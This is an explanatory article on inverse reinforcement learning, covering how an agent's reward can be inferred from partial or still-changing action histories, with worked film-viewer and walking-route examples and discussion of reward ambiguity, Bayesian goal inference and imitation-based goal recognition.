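# Recovering an agent's utility from partial action histories by inverse reinforcement learning

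## The problem and the terms it uses

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given and the reward must be inferred. The agent may be a driver, a doctor, an animal or a computer program. Most methods assume that the agent already pursues its own goals well and that the observer has watched it carry out the whole task. Often, however, the observer has only part of the record, and the agent was still learning at the time.

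*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film service whose user is still finding out which films she likes. She tries a range of genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. The service records each choice but not how much she enjoyed it, and it must infer her taste before she has settled on it because it has to recommend something tonight. Suppose that she spent her first twelve evenings on four comedies, then three dramas, two westerns and three thrillers. Counting titles would make comedy her favourite. Someone who considered the order might choose thrillers, or suspect that she is about to try a fifth genre. Each of these conclusions depends on an assumption about how she chooses.

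The viewer is the *learner*, the agent whose behaviour supplies the evidence and whose habits may still be improving. The service is the *observer*, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a "predictor". *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) follows an older convention, the reverse of the one here, in which the observer is the "learner" and the observed agent is the "expert".

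### The decision process

Nearly all of this work describes the learner's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. The *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls everything in the MDP except the reward the *environment*. The term is convenient because the environment is usually the part the observer knows.

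A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its *return* is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

This sum is also the learner's *utility*, the quantity that the observer supposes the learner to pursue. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return that the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. When that policy is the best one available, the action values satisfy

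Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ open there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation.

An observer needs to distinguish reward from action value. Suppose the viewer can watch either the slow first half of a two-part film or a comedy. The first half gives her a reward of 1 tonight and access to a second half worth 10 tomorrow, while the comedy gives her 8 tonight and leads to nothing further. With γ = 0.9, the slow film has an action value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, against 8 for the comedy, so she should choose the film. With γ = 0.5, the film's value falls to 6 and she should choose the comedy, though her tastes are the same. An observer who assumes she picks whatever she will enjoy most tonight would wrongly infer that the patient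 viewer enjoys the slow first half more than the comedy.

### The standard inverse problem

Russell (1998) posed the problem under the name "inverse reinforcement learning" in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Arora and Doshi note that he had computational models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) addresses the problem of finding a reward function given "observed, optimal behavior". Two of its three algorithms assume that the observer knows the entire policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. The third handles the case that the abstract calls more realistic, in which the observer has a finite set of observed trajectories.

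In Arora and Doshi's formulation, the observer is given a set of demonstrated trajectories and a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward function is missing. The task is to find the reward function that best explains the trajectories. In the classical version, the observer sees every state and action without error and knows the transition probabilities, but never sees a reward. Even with this information, the answer is not unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

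Arora and Doshi favour recovering a reward over copying behaviour because a policy tends to break when the environment changes, even slightly, whereas a reward function can carry over. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives a similar reason, that someone who knows the rewards can forecast future behaviour, possibly in a different environment. At the largest scale, according to Rawat and Rust (2026) in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes it recommended improved a global measure of quality by 16 to 24%. That size is exceptional, and much of the theory concerns MDPs small enough to write out as a table.

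The standard problem also assumes that the agent's policy is fixed and is optimal or close to it. The data set in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) is typical. It is a log of states, actions and next states drawn independently from a single expert policy. If the policy never changes, the order of the observations carries no information about the reward, so the observer can pool them all. The assumption is reasonable for an experienced helicopter pilot, one of the field's early subjects, but poor for the viewer in her first month.

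The observer also assumes that the person is acting directly for the reward, even when that is an inefficient way to convey a preference. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) counts this assumption as a shortcoming of the approach. For example, someone who wants coffee at eight every morning can say so far more easily than they can make it at eight for several days while a machine watches.

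### Choice with noise

Strict optimality causes a statistical difficulty. In general an optimal policy picks one best action in each state and gives the others probability zero. People in the same observed state nevertheless do different things, as Rawat and Rust point out, and a model that allows only one action there cannot account for it. Observers therefore usually assume that the agent chooses better actions more often, without always choosing the best. The most common version is the *Boltzmann* rule, also known as softmax or multinomial logit:

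π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. An agent that follows the rule is *Boltzmann-rational*. The number β, zero or larger, sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes close to always taking the best action. (Economists often write β for the discount factor, as Rawat and Rust and Kang do; here the discount factor is always γ.)

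With the patient viewer's two action values, 10 for the slow film and 8 for the comedy, and β = 0.5, the probability that she picks the slow film is

exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(4)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

When the slow film's value is higher by 2, the probability of choosing it is 0.88 at β = 1 and above 0.99 at β = 3. Adding 100 to both action values leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on β times the gap between the values. An observer who sees the slow film chosen 73% of the time can conclude that this product is about 1, but cannot tell whether the gap is 2 and β is 0.5 or the gap is 1 and β is 1.

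Authors differ on which action value to use in the formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the ordinary one given above, with a maximum over next actions. Rawat and Rust and Kang use a "soft" action value, in which a smoothed maximum, (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′)), replaces the strict one. The two converge as β grows, but at low β an observer who assumes the wrong one will misjudge the reward.

The rule can also mislead when the agent is still learning. Suppose the viewer does not know how good the second half of the film is and expects it to be worth 4, when it is worth 10. She values the slow film at 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and the comedy at 8, so with β = 0.5 she picks the slow film only about 15% of the time. An observer who assumes she has full knowledge will conclude that she prefers comedies, and will become more confident after more evenings of the same kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress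 that Boltzmann rationality describes an agent that fails to optimise fully, and does not itself model learning or exploration. To represent a learner, they add the assumption that the agent's estimates of value approach the truth over time.

Economists study a closely related problem called *dynamic discrete choice*, which Rawat and Rust trace to a 1987 paper by Rust. In these models, a person always chooses the best option, but which option is best depends partly on a private shock to preferences that the economist cannot see. In the common machine-learning version, the agent instead gains directly from varying its actions. Kang proves that the two models give the same choice probabilities when their scales are matched, so no one could use a log of states and actions to distinguish them.

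### What a partial record contains

An *episode* is one run of a task from start to finish, and a *prefix* is the part of a record from its start up to some time. In Arora and Doshi's main example, a driver has to merge into a busy motorway behind a car already in the lane. An observer with only the first few seconds of the record sees the driver ease off the accelerator. If the driver is experienced, the policy is the same throughout, and the observer can combine this fragment with fragments of other merges by the same driver. The observer does not see the states the driver has yet to reach, or the outcome the early actions were preparing for. The two-part film raises the same difficulty, because a record that stops after the first night fits both a viewer who loves slow films and one who sits through them for the ending.

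The film viewer's first twelve evenings are a prefix of a *learning history*, which differs from the driver's few seconds because the policy changes along the way. Pooling the actions is now a mistake, since an early comedy and a late thriller came from different policies. The observer does see the order of events, including what the learner tried once and dropped and what it went back to. But the observer cannot see the rewards that prompted each change, the learner's estimates of value, or the policy at any given moment, which may have produced a single action before it changed again. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) studies this problem for a learner that adjusts the parameters of its policy step by step. The observer sees every state and action and knows the learning rate (the size of the adjustments), but the paper identifies the missing policy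 parameters at each step as the main difficulty.

A *checkpoint* supplies some of what is missing. It is a snapshot of the learner's policy at one moment of its training, of the kind that engineers save when they train a program; nobody can take one of a film viewer. How much the observer gets from it depends on the access. Sometimes the observer can only run the saved policy and watch. With fuller access the observer can read off the action probabilities, or the parameters themselves, and can ask what the policy would do in states that the learner never visited. For a Boltzmann-rational learner the probabilities give differences in action value directly:

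log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = β(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

Rawat and Rust derive this relation, with the scale set to one, and note that it identifies only the differences between values. If the agent is learning, these differences also reflect its own estimates at the time of the snapshot, which may be wrong. If the viewer's mistaken policy had been a checkpoint, the observer would have read a log-odds of −1.7 for the slow film, which accurately measures her mistaken belief. A later checkpoint, saved once she knew how good the ending was, would give +1. Together, the checkpoints show which way experience shifted her preference, but not what she watched in between or how quickly she changed her mind.

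The terms *prefix-based* and *checkpoint-based* describe the evidence rather than an established taxonomy, and the cases overlap. Abdel Sadek and colleagues place all the learning inside one long episode, so the beginning of the episode is also the beginning of the learning history. An engineer who saves a checkpoint after every update and logs every action has a learning history with the policies attached, which is close to the complete record that the observer in the 2024 paper lacks.

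## Which utilities the same behaviour leaves possible

Even a complete record of a learner's behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose the observer knows the environment and has watched a learner whose policy has stopped changing, long enough to see every state many times. In each state, the share of visits on which the learner took each action then converges on the policy, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that the ambiguity about the reward can remain even with unlimited data, and they analyse how much it matters for different uses of the inferred reward.

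A slightly longer version of the two-part film example shows where the ambiguity comes from. The viewer still gets a reward of 1 for the slow first half, 10 for the second half, and 8 for the comedy, which ends the episode. On the second night, she can also switch off the television, for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, she watches both halves of the film.

### Constants and scale

The zero reward fits this behaviour, as it fits any other. In a task that never ends, every constant reward does too. Adding a constant c to an existing reward in such a task doesn't change which actions are best, because it raises every action value by the same amount, c/(1 − γ).

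*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, restricts this last point to problems where episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. The film example doesn't meet that condition, because the comedy takes one night and the slow film takes two. If we subtract 5 from every reward, the slow film has an action value of −4 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 and the comedy has 3, so the viewer should now choose the comedy.

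Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which action is best. If the learner models the viewer as Boltzmann-rational with an unknown β, a change in β can cancel the scaling. The film service therefore cannot learn from choices alone whether this viewer cares about films more than her brother does, though it can still rank the films for each of them.

### Potential shaping

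Potential shaping alters the reward much more thoroughly. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state. Whenever the learner moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. For a reward that depends only on the state and action, the shaped version uses the average over next states:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over the first T steps of a trajectory, the discounted additions come to

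[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the term vanishes as long as the final state has a potential of zero. The return then changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the learner does, so shaping doesn't change the best policy. Starting the same sum from any state s shows that every action value there falls by Φ(s). The gaps between action values therefore stay the same, and so do the action probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational learner.

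In the film example, set the potential to 10 on the second night and to zero elsewhere:

| Choice | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow first half | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Comedy | 8 | 8 |
| Second half | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
| Switching off on the second night | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

Under the original reward, the viewer sits through a dull beginning for the sake of the ending. Under the shaped reward, the viewer loves the beginning, gets nothing from the ending and hates to leave a film unfinished. Both viewers value the slow film at 10 and the comedy at 8 on the first night, and both value the ending 10 higher than switching off on the second night, so even a complete record of their actions cannot distinguish them.

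### States and actions the learner avoids

An optimal learner also leaves parts of the environment unexplored. With γ = 0.5 the viewer chooses the comedy every time, so she never reaches the second night of the slow film. Even if the observer knew the two first-night rewards, the reward for the second half could be anything up to 14, at which the slow film would equal the comedy in value (1 + 0.5 × 14 = 8). Her behaviour sets no lower limit, so the reward could also be −1000.

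A Boltzmann-rational learner eventually takes every available action, but this may take a long time. When β = 3 and the slow film's utility is higher by 2, the viewer picks the comedy about once in 400 evenings. A record of twelve evenings would probably contain no such choice, so the observer would have little idea how much lower the comedy's utility is.

### The feasible reward set

The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour. For a single demonstrator that has finished learning and now acts optimally, *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines this set using the *advantage* of an action, which is the action's value minus the value of following the demonstrator's policy from the same state. A reward function belongs to the set if no action in any state has a positive advantage, since a positive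 advantage would mean that the demonstrator could have done better.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formula for the members of the set in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The version for discounted tasks is

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − G(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state. G(s, a) is the demonstrator's loss from taking action a once in state s and then returning to its policy. It must be zero for the actions the demonstrator takes, and it can be any non-negative number for the others.

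Setting V and G to zero gives the zero reward. The set also contains the true reward, all its shaped versions, and a reward that is 1 for each action the demonstrator takes and 0 for every other action. In the film example, the original and shaped rewards in the table have the same G, which is 2 for the comedy and 10 for switching off. They differ only in V on the second night, which is 10 for the original reward and 0 for the shaped one.

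With n states, k actions in each and one chosen action per state, V contributes n free numbers and G contributes n(k − 1), for a total of nk, the number of entries in the reward function. Watching an optimal demonstrator therefore yields only inequalities and does not determine any entry. Requiring G to be strictly positive for every untaken action makes the demonstrator's policy the only optimal one. This excludes the zero reward but still allows the true reward multiplied by one millionth.

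Earlier versions of the definition also assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, including those it never visits, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) notes. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) handles the unvisited states by bounding the feasible set between a smaller set and a larger one. The smaller set contains only rewards that fit every possible behaviour in those states, so all actions there must be equally good. The larger set contains any reward that fits at least one possible behaviour. If the observer does not know how far ahead the demonstrator plans, each candidate is a reward paired with a planning horizon, as in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Data from imperfect demonstrators can shrink the feasible set considerably, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024).

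### What noisy choice determines

Noise in the learner's choices can tell the observer more than perfect optimality does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study an *entropy-regularised* agent, which maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. If the bonus has weight 1/β, the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with soft action values, so that log π(a|s) = β(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) is the soft value of the state. Replacing Q by the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

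R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Their theorem concerns a single environment and a known policy that gives every action a positive probability. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has v as its value function, so the policy fixes the reward up to a free function of state. The formula for the reward has the same form as the one for an optimal demonstrator, except that the choice probabilities now determine the last term. The observer can therefore measure how much worse each action is, whereas with an optimal demonstrator only the sign of the difference was known.

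With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the choice probabilities supply n(k − 1) independent constraints, which leaves n degrees of freedom. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with a version of this result. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to more general state and action spaces, and shows that changing the reward only in states that the agent reaches with probability zero also leaves its trajectories unchanged.

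The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward equal to (1/β) log π(a|s). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this as a convenient representative of all the rewards that fit. If the viewer picks the slow film 73% of the time and β is 0.5, the slow film's reward is −0.63 and the comedy's is −2.63. The difference of 2 is the correct difference in action value, but setting v = 0 puts all of it down to her enjoyment tonight and none to the ending. Cao and colleagues remark that many methods make the same assumption without stating it, and so treat the agent as short-sighted.

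### Predictions in the same environment and in a changed one

This ambiguity doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict the same learner in the same environment. Every reward in the entropy-regularised family gives the same choice probabilities, including the log-policy reward, under which future states don't affect the choice. If the demonstrator is optimal, the observer must also exclude rewards that make several actions equally good. The zero reward, for example, is consistent with any behaviour, so it can't be used to predict which action the demonstrator will take. Errors about unvisited states don't affect the predictions until something causes the learner to enter one.

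If the service withdraws the second half of the film, the viewer should switch to the comedy under the original reward (8 against 1), but keep choosing the slow film under the shaped reward (10 against 8). Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards equivalent under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. The error here arises because the observer has included the shaping term in the reward for an action. The slow first half received 9 extra points because it could lead to a second night, and those points stay in the table even when a second night is no longer possible. If the reward depended on the actual move from one state to the next, the viewer would no longer receive those points, which is why shaping in that form preserves optimal policies in every environment.

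For some changes, both rewards give the same prediction. If the service pays the viewer a known bonus worth 3 for watching the comedy, both predict that she will watch it, since the comedy now has a value of 11 against 10. Rawat and Rust cite research into which such predictions hold despite the ambiguity.

To determine the rest, the observer has to add an assumption or another kind of evidence. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of zero from then on. In the film example, setting the reward for switching off to zero would rule out the shaped column, which has −10 there. But if the viewer does hate leaving films unfinished, the observer will choose the wrong column, even though it fits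 her behaviour perfectly.

Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. Some policies are incompatible with every such reward, so the data can sometimes refute this assumption. Cao and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds and the actions lead to sufficiently varied next states, the policy determines the reward up to a constant. The next states are not varied enough if, for example, day and night states strictly alternate. Adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time one then leaves behaviour unchanged. Observing the agent in a second, sufficiently different environment can also remove the free function.

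### Separating the reward from the way of planning

All these results depend on an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent this step as a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and has to infer both p and R. Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy.

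A less contrived example negates both the reward and the planner. A rational viewer values the slow film at 10 and the comedy at 8, and picks the film with the higher value. An anti-rational viewer values them at −10 and −8, and reliably picks the film with the lower value. Both choose the slow film. In general, for any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces exactly the same policy as (p, R). Observing the two viewers in a second environment would not distinguish them, because they behave alike there too. The Boltzmann rule excludes the anti-rational viewer only because it requires β to be zero or larger.

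The two pairs agree on every prediction, so an observer who only forecasts behaviour can ignore the difference. But the difference matters for a service meant to please the viewer, because the second viewer would be better off with the films she avoids. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the service follows, its regret under some reward function that fits the viewer's behaviour is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could incur under any reward.

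Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out degenerate ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Given any pair that fits the behaviour, a short extra piece of code can compute the policy and turn it into a degenerate pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards together with a reward of zero. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. Another short piece of code can negate the reward and make the planner negate its input, which leaves the policy unchanged. They argue that counting running time as well as length does not avoid the problem.

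These proofs show that simplicity does not guarantee the right answer, but they do not show that it selects a wrong one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair ten bits longer than another starts at odds of about 1 to 1,000. Two pairs of "comparable" length can still differ by ten bits. But the choice of programming language can decide which pair is shorter, and observing behaviour cannot change the odds afterwards.

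Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is considerably more complex than the simplest one. They argue that a reasonable pair must encode the size of every human bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for deciding. The first point is weaker than it looks, because a person's policy already contains all the effects of those biases and must be complex too. If the brain does contain something like goals and a method of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour might use that very pair. However, a reasonable pair must specify which choices are mistakes as well as what the choices are, and this takes extra code unless the mistakes are easy to compute from the policy.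 The question remains open, but the negated pair is a more serious difficulty because it does not depend on the conjecture.

The observer can also look for evidence about the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently. She may want his money and be relying on the odds of the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence to mean that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two rewards are exact opposites. If the observer could read her decision procedure and found that it calculates card odds and ignores Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more plausible, provided the observer had interpreted the parts of the procedure correctly. Tasks with an obvious goal can also help. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis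 players in which Anderson and colleagues assume that a server wants to win the game, and can then infer what the server believes about each type of serve.

Each of these inferences still rests on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a judgement about goals or rationality that cannot be derived from observation alone. In the tennis study, the assumption is that professionals are not trying to lose. Such an assumption is easiest to support when the learner is a program. An engineer who wrote the update rule may know that each step pushes the policy towards higher reward, which rules out the anti-rational planner. The film service has no such knowledge of how its viewer chooses, so it has to assume that she usually picks what she expects to enjoy.

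## Inferring utility from the beginning of an episode

An observer who has assumed how a learner turns rewards into actions can start estimating the reward from a handful of actions. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home on foot, with a grocery store to the northeast and her workplace to the southeast. An observer who wants to help her has to guess her destination while she is still walking. If she has made both trips many times, her policy is fixed, unlike that of someone still learning the streets, and the observer is missing only the end of the episode.

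### One update per action

The observer begins with a *prior* P(R), a probability for each candidate reward function R before the walker has taken a step. For each candidate, the observer computes the policy π_R of a learner who pursues it, for example with the Boltzmann rule. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of R after t actions:

P(R | s₀, a₀, …, s_t) ∝ P(R) × π_R(a₀|s₀) × π_R(a₁|s₁) × … × π_R(a_{t−1}|s_{t−1}).

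The sign ∝ means that the observer divides by the total over all candidates so that the probabilities add up to one. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) also includes the transition probabilities in the likelihood of a trajectory, but these are the same for every R and cancel here. The posterior after one action is the prior for the next, so the observer can update during the walk.

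Suppose that the grocery and the workplace are equally likely beforehand, and that both routes start with the same three blocks east. Both goals give those steps the same probability, so the posterior stays at 0.5 for three blocks. Then the routes part. Each step north has probability 0.9 if she is going to the grocery and 0.1 if she is going to work. After one such step the posterior for the grocery is 0.9, and after two it is

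0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.988.

Each step north multiplies the odds by 9, so even odds become 9 to 1 after one step and 81 to 1 after two. The prior still matters this early in the walk. If the observer knows that she goes to work on four days out of five, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same two steps give probabilities of 0.69 and then 0.95.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, saw this pattern when a triangle moved through a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons as the candidate goals. From about the third step, the moves were evidence against the magenta balloon, and this evidence became clearer from the tenth, when the triangle entered a corridor. The corridor led towards all the other balloons, so the posterior could not yet separate them. Later the triangle changed course, and the posterior settled on the green balloon only after the entrance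 to another corridor.

### Unfinished episodes

The observer does not need to see the walker arrive, because each π_R comes from action values, and a step north already has a high value under the grocery reward. The unseen part of the walk drops out of the calculation because the probabilities of all its possible continuations add up to one under any reward.

This holds only if the reason the ending is missing does not depend on what the ending was. A camera that fails after five blocks causes no problem. But if a shop keeps the first five blocks of every walk that ended in the shop and deletes all other records, the observer needs to account for that selection.

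Some methods compare *features* instead, and these give wrong results on an unfinished episode. A feature is a measurement of the state, such as whether the walker is at the grocery, and the reward is a weighted sum of features. In maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010, the observer adjusts the weights until the predicted walks have the same average features as the recorded ones. An observer who compares five recorded blocks with complete simulated walks will find no visit to the grocery in the record and will lower the weight on groceries.

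The correct adjustment follows from an exact formula that Shah and colleagues derive for complete trajectories. It is a sum with one term per step, and an observer can stop it after k actions. If nothing in the environment is random, most of the terms cancel and leave

f(s₀) + … + f(s_{k−1}) + F(s_k) − F(s₀).

Here f(s) is the list of features of state s, and F(s) is the list of feature totals the current weights predict from s to the end of the episode. Naive matching leaves out F(s_k), the features the walker has yet to collect. Suppose that under the current weights, half of all walks from home end at the grocery, as do nine in ten of the walks that reach the fifth block. The formula gives 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the grocery feature, so the observer should raise its weight. Naive matching gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

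Cutting the simulated walks to five blocks as well removes the mismatch, but then neither set reaches the grocery, so comparing them gives no information about the most important feature.

### From a short list of goals to all reward functions

With two candidates the observer can compute the posterior by hand, but there are infinitely many possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) deals with this by random sampling. The observer starts from some reward function, proposes a small change to it, and computes the new action values. The observer accepts the change if it raises the product of prior and action probabilities, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one. After many rounds, the observer will have visited each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability.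 The drawback is that the observer must solve a new planning problem for nearly every proposal.

The samples also show what the record leaves uncertain. After five blocks, they would vary widely in the rewards they assign to streets the walker has not come near. Some of this variation would remain however long the record is, because the posterior odds between a reward and its potential-shaped version always equal the prior odds.

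*Action understanding as inverse planning*, by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), avoids much of this by considering only rewards for reaching particular goals. The observer runs a planner once for each goal and applies the update above, hence the name *inverse planning*. Baker and colleagues proposed it as an account of how people interpret each other's movements. The short list of goals excludes the shaped versions of each one. It also excludes a pharmacy the observer hasn't thought of, so a walker on her way there will seem to be taking an odd route to one of the listed places.

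Orseau and colleagues also adopt Baker and colleagues' point that people often change goals on the way. Suppose the walker goes two blocks north after the fork and then turns back south. An observer who assumes a single goal lowers the odds for the grocery from 81 to 9, which still leaves the posterior at 0.9. If the observer instead allows a 10% chance that the goal changes before each step after the first one north, the posterior falls to about 0.45. This observer is slightly less confident earlier on, with a posterior of 0.976 rather than 0.988 after the second block north.

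People also make mistakes because they do not plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models an agent that does a limited amount of search for a plan, carries out part of it and then plans again. Its algorithm, sequential inverse plan search, keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the agent acts, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action, extends the plans that have run out, and replaces unlikely guesses with copies of likelier ones.

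What an observer can infer from a mistake can depend on how far ahead they assume the agent plans. Suppose a cul-de-sac points towards the grocery. A walker who had planned the whole route might enter it with probability 0.01 whether she was going to the grocery or to work, so the observer would learn nothing about her goal from seeing her do so. A short-sighted walker might enter it with probability 0.4 on the way to the grocery and 0.01 on the way to work. Her wrong turning would then raise the probability that she is going to the grocery from 0.5 to 0.98.

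### Learning a person's habits from earlier trips

Habits are harder to derive from a planner. In Elhadad and colleagues' example, two routes to the grocery take equally long, but the walker prefers the one that starts north and crosses a park. An observer who assumes only that she takes a shortest route can't tell from her first blocks east whether she is going to the grocery or to work. But if she starts 5% of her grocery trips and 95% of her work trips by walking east, the first block alone lowers the posterior for the grocery from 0.5 to 0.05. The three blocks in the fork example were neutral only because both goals made them equally likely.

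GRAIL, short for Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning, replaces the planner with a record of earlier trips. The observer collects demonstrations for each candidate goal and trains one policy per goal to imitate them, detours included. When a new, partial trajectory arrives, the observer feeds its states to every policy and compares the predicted actions with the real ones. The score of goal g after T actions is

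−(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²,

the average squared error with a minus sign, and the goal with the highest score wins. This takes no planning at the time of the guess.

GRAIL can train its policy in different ways. Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction of actions from states. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also fits a reward, but GRAIL uses only the policy.

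Elhadad and colleagues rebuilt the park example in a nine-by-nine grid with two goals and ten biased trajectories for each. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time from the opening part of the walk, while a recogniser that learned its policies by maximising reward did about as well as guessing. The habit was synthetic and perfectly regular, so the test shows that imitation can capture a consistent bias, but not how consistent people are.

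The score ranks the goals but is not a posterior. If the noise in the actions is normally distributed with a constant, known variance, the total squared error determines the log-likelihood up to a constant. The score uses the average error instead, so it doesn't reflect how evidence accumulates as more actions are observed. A lead of 0.1 in the average is ten times stronger evidence, in log-odds, after thirty actions than after three. Elhadad and colleagues suggest calibrated probabilities as a next step.

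GRAIL also returns a label from a fixed list of goals rather than a reward, and it is designed for an environment that stays the same. If the city closes the park, the imitated policy still predicts that the agent will walk through it.

### Whether there is a goal at all

All these methods rank some goal as the most likely even when the moving object has none, because they only compare goals with one another. Orseau and colleagues also consider the possibility that the object is a *device*, which the observer describes directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, rather than an *agent*, which the observer describes by the function it optimises. A thermostat fits both descriptions about equally well. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing it as trying to win is far shorter than listing its weights.

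The test gives each explanation a prior probability of one half and asks how well it predicts the trajectory:

P(agent | trajectory) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

M_agent is the probability of the actions given the inputs, averaged over all the candidate goals, and M_device is the same average over all the candidate rules. The averaging penalises flexibility, because an explanation that could have fitted almost any trajectory gives each one only a small probability.

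The balloon world has four goals. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over ε too. A device's move depends on the kind of cell in front of it and its last move. This gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules.

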